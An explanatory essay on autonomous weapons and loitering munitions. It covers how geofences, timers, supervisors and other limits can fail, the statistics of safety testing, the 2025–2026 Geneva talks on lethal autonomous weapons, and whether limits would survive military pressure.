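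The chance that a civilian vehicle enters an area rises with both the size of the area and the length of the operation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vehicle enters any given square mile once every 1,000 hours on average, and that arrivals are independent. Over 100 square miles and 24 hours, the expected number of arrivals is 0.001 × 100 × 24 = 2.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2.4), or 91 per cent. Over 10 square miles and 2 hours, the chance is 2 per cent. Real arrivals are less regular because refugees often travel in convoys, so an area may stay empty for days and then fill within an hour.

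The weather can change quickly, and the weapon moves. At 20 metres per second, it could travel 72 kilometres in an hour, enough to cross from farmland into a suburb and out again. The target moves too, and a tank crew that notices a drone has good reason to drive into the nearest town.

Trumbull doesn't conclude that such uncertainty makes the weapons unlawful. The law requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on the available information, and circumstances can also change while a conventional long-range weapon is in flight. The comparison is fair, but a cruise missile might fly for half an hour to a place someone has already examined, while the munition can operate for a whole day across 100 square miles.

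Trumbull also imagines a munition that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. A commander could use it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses normally park. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a real target. The commander still wouldn't know when or where the weapon would strike, but would have much less reason to fear that it would hit a bus carrying children.

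These measures use information about school timetables that the weapon doesn't have. They also depend on those timetables still applying. In a war, the schools may have closed, and the authorities may be using the buses to evacuate people at night. Somebody therefore has to check that the timetables still apply, as well as checking the limit itself.

### How each means of enforcement can fail

A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon's software. The weapon repeatedly compares its estimated position with the boundary, and turns back or disarms if it gets too close. Jamming can drown out the satellite signals it uses to estimate its position, and spoofing can replace them with false ones. A weapon that loses the signals can use motion sensors instead, but their errors add up. If its estimate of its speed is wrong by 1 metre per second, its estimated position is wrong by 60 metres after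 a minute and by 1.8 kilometres after half an hour.

A designer can make the weapon stay farther inside the boundary as its position becomes less certain. In the 4-kilometre square, a margin of 500 metres on every side leaves 56 per cent of the area usable. A margin of 1 kilometre leaves 25 per cent, and one of 1.8 kilometres leaves only 1 per cent, so the weapon would have to end its mission soon after half an hour of jamming. This is safe, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon by jamming alone, so an army will be tempted to accept a smaller margin. Spoofing is harder to guard against, because the weapon's calculated position can be badly wrong while its calculated uncertainty stays small.

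Even a perfect geofence confines only the weapon. It doesn't keep civilians out or correct an old map that shows fields where there is now a camp.

An onboard timer is more dependable, since it needs no outside signal, but what the weapon does when the time runs out can be dangerous. If it destroys itself, it explodes wherever it is, unless it has first flown to a safe place. If it disarms and lands, it leaves explosives that a child might pick up.

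Visibility is hard to check. A small sensor can shine light into the air and measure how much the droplets scatter, but this covers only the air next to the weapon, so it can miss a bank of fog between the weapon and a target a kilometre away. A camera's view includes all of that air, but Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images.

Software can also check for inputs that differ from its training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. One common method records the average and spread of these features in the training images, then flags any new image that lies farther from the average than, say, 99 per cent of the training images did. The check might flag an image of a whiteout, so that the weapon holds fire. But it may well fail to flag an excavator that the software mistakes for a tank, because the mistake happens when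 the excavator's features are close to a tank's.

With that setting, the check also flags 1 per cent of ordinary images, so a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false warning every ten seconds on average. Designers will probably require several warnings in a row, at the risk of ignoring something that appears only briefly.

A human supervisor can notice things that no designer thought of, such as a line of people carrying suitcases, but needs a working link and enough time. Suppose one person watches 20 munitions, each of which needs attention every ten minutes, and each case takes 45 seconds to judge. That person would have 90 minutes of work every hour. With four munitions it would be a manageable 18 minutes. Even a manageable workload may not be enough, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only one system to watch.

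Remote deactivation needs a communications link, and designers have to choose what the weapon does when that link fails. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the signal. If it continues until it receives an order to stop, jamming prevents its own user from stopping it. Armies often want autonomy because they expect jamming, so they have a strong incentive to choose the second design.

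Combining safeguards gives less protection than it seems to, because a single condition can make several fail at once. Jamming can disable the geofence, cut off the supervisor and block the deactivation signal, and fog can cause both the unfamiliar-input check and the person detector to fail. Only the timer is largely unaffected by either jamming or fog.

### Landmines as weapons that outlast their situation

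Most landmines have no timer to disable them. An army may lay them along a front line that few civilians would approach, but the mines remain after the war ends and the land becomes pasture. Mines laid around El Alamein in Egypt in 1942 were still killing and injuring people decades later.

A mine can also leave its approved area. In 2014, floods and landslides in Bosnia and Herzegovina moved mines from the war of the 1990s, along with some of their warning signs. The records and fences then no longer showed where those mines were.

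The 1996 rules on mines were meant to limit time as well as place. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be designed so that at least 90 per cent destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines that met this standard, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. These figures are design requirements, and mines in the field may do worse. Even ten working mines are enough to keep people off the land, because nobody can tell them from the deactivated ones by looking.

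Under the same rules, several of the duties that normally apply to an attack apply when a soldier lays a mine, even though it may explode much later. The ICRC uses this to support its view that the user of any autonomous weapon must judge the possible strikes when activating it.

Loitering munitions run out of power within hours or days, so few could outlast a war in this way. They can still leave unexploded remains, but these no longer choose targets. The comparison fits better for weapons that wait, such as sea mines, sentry guns with their own power supply and uncrewed submarines on long patrols.

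### How many trials it takes to show that a weapon is safe

Keeping a weapon within its domain helps only if it performs well enough there, which someone has to establish by testing. Suppose testers show it *n* non-targets, one at a time and independently, and it attacks none of them. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

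(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 100. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In the worked comparison, the drone needed an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to be as safe in the city as at sea. Showing that it meets this rate takes about 300,000 trials with no errors, or about 474,000 with one.

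The result applies only to the conditions of the trials, so each combination of conditions needs its own trials. Five kinds of terrain, five of weather and three levels of light make 75 combinations, and 300,000 trials in each makes 22.5 million. If every test flight passed over 100 suitable objects, this would take 225,000 flights, or about 31 years at 20 flights a day, plus any time spent waiting for conditions such as sandstorms and snow.

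Because this programme allows no mistakes, even a good weapon would almost certainly fail it. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the requirement, would still make about 22 or 23 mistakes in 22.5 million trials. Allowing some mistakes is sensible but makes the programme longer.

Repeated pictures of the same object don't count as independent trials. Suppose testers photograph 300 vehicles 1,000 times each, and the results for any one vehicle have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per vehicle and ρ is the correlation. The 300,000 images are equivalent to only about 3,000 independent trials, so a test with no errors shows that the error rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000.

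#### Simulation

A computer can run 22.5 million simulated trials quite cheaply, and it can simulate a sandstorm whenever the testers want one. But the simulation contains only what its designers put into it. Suppose that one real object in 10,000 is a type of farm machine that the software always mistakes for a tank, and nobody has modelled this machine. The weapon could make no mistakes in simulation and still have an error rate ten times the limit in real use.

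Real trials can uncover such gaps, but it would take about 30,000 independent trials to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these machines. That is a large number for a single terrain, and rarer problems would be more likely to be missed. Simulation is good for finding faults but much weaker as proof that none remain. Artificial weather has misled researchers before, when one method nearly doubled a detector's score in artificial fog but did not improve it in real fog.

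#### Pooling results

Testers could also combine the results from all 75 conditions. If the error rate is the same in each, 300,000 trials in total are enough, or 4,000 per condition. That is a strong assumption. Suppose the weapon makes no mistakes in 74 conditions but has an error rate of 1 in 4,000 in a snowy town at dusk. Its average error rate across all the conditions is then 1 in 300,000, which is well within the limit. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 4,000 trials in the snowy town, even though its error rate there is 25 times the limit.

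A more careful method estimates separate effects for terrain, weather and light, then adds them up. This needs far fewer trials than treating each combination as new, but it works only if the effects don't interact, and they often do. Lis and colleagues found in their tests that slightly blurring the pictures helped in daylight but hurt in snow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that AI performance can also drop sharply because of differences a human would consider irrelevant, so engineers may not know which conditions are similar enough to pool.

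#### Narrowing the domain

The most effective way to reduce the testing is to approve the weapon for fewer environments. Restricting it to the open sea removes four of the five terrains. It also allows a higher error rate, because with only ten other vessels in the area, a rate of 1 in 100 keeps the expected wrong attacks at 0.1. Fifteen combinations of weather and light at 300 trials each come to 4,500 trials, one five-thousandth of the original number. A navy could run that many, although it should demand more if one of the ten vessels might be a ferry.

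This is a strong practical argument for confining the weapons, even if the sea is hard to perceive. If the weapon makes too many mistakes in sea fog, a test of this size has a good chance of showing it. But testers probably couldn't confirm that the weapon met the error rate required for the city, even if it did.

The calculations assume the weapon in use is the same as the one tested. Weapons whose software keeps learning after activation break this assumption, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

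### What the Geneva talks have settled

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the main steps. In 2016 the convention's parties decided to set up the current group of government experts. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that existing law applies and that people remain responsible, but states could not agree on whether to write a treaty.

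The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft of possible rules from 2024. The December 2025 version contained several of the limits that a weapon's operational design domain would state. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter". The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement. The draft also calls for states to test the weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use.

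The draft said that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than its outright prohibition on using weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition with a self-destruct timer but no way to recall it would have complied.

Delegates kept changing the text. The July 2026 draft called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for adequately predictable and reliable target identification. But it no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked states to restore this limit. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another full draft dated 3 September, a day before the session was due to end.

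The group adopted its report overnight on 4–5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, design and development, but still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch blames the dilution on states including Russia and the United States, which insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Removing the reference to reliability matters particularly for testing. A state that has to anticipate a weapon's effects still needs to know how often the weapon makes mistakes, but this is no longer explicit in the text.

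Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the September text as non-binding. Some governments also read it narrowly. In a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, Türkiye's delegate said that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a munition could still search on its own for hours within parameters a person had approved.

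In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, as 163 of them had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Within the convention, 70 of the 128 parties had backed negotiations by September, but a majority is not enough because the parties decide by consensus.

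Non-binding measures may still be worth having. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard objects to treating a treaty as the only form of success. Some governments think that political declarations and guidance can influence behaviour and make later law easier to achieve. Others fear that a modest agreement now would prevent a stronger one. The first group has a reasonable case on limits to place and duration, since an army could adopt a standard way of stating a weapon's operational design domain without a treaty, though the standard would do little to restrain an army that preferred not to use it.

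### Whether limits would survive military pressure

A commander who is losing a battle has a strong incentive to widen the limits on a weapon's use. If the commander extends the approved area by 10 per cent each time the enemy moves just outside it, the area will be about 2.6 times its original size after ten extensions, even though no single extension looked reckless. The weapon's earlier record will seem to support each extension, even where the new ground contains more people and more objects that resemble targets.

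States do the same with treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. All five were democracies with a good record of keeping such agreements, and none was at war. This is strong evidence that governments can abandon even a binding rule about an indiscriminate weapon when they feel threatened. But most parties stayed in, and the five announced their departure openly and followed the treaty's procedure.

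The best evidence that a weapon can be kept within its approved conditions comes from long practice with defensive systems, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Militaries have generally limited these weapons to narrow tasks under supervision, although the ICRC says such limits are not always effective. Militaries can also tighten limits under pressure. After Patriots killed friendly aircrew in the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army required a person to decide on every Patriot attack against aircraft.

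This record is encouraging but may not carry over to munitions that search for targets. A ship's gun has a short range and goes only where the ship goes, so its hardware does much to limit the area it can threaten. The restrictions also protect its users' own aircraft, which fly nearby. The area and duration of a loitering munition's search are mostly set in software, and a commander can change them in seconds. The people endangered by loosening these settings may all be on the other side of the front.

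A state could make those settings harder to change, for example by requiring a second officer's approval to enlarge the area and by keeping a record of changes that the commander can't erase. This would probably prevent many hasty enlargements in the field, but it wouldn't stop a government from changing the limits for its whole army.
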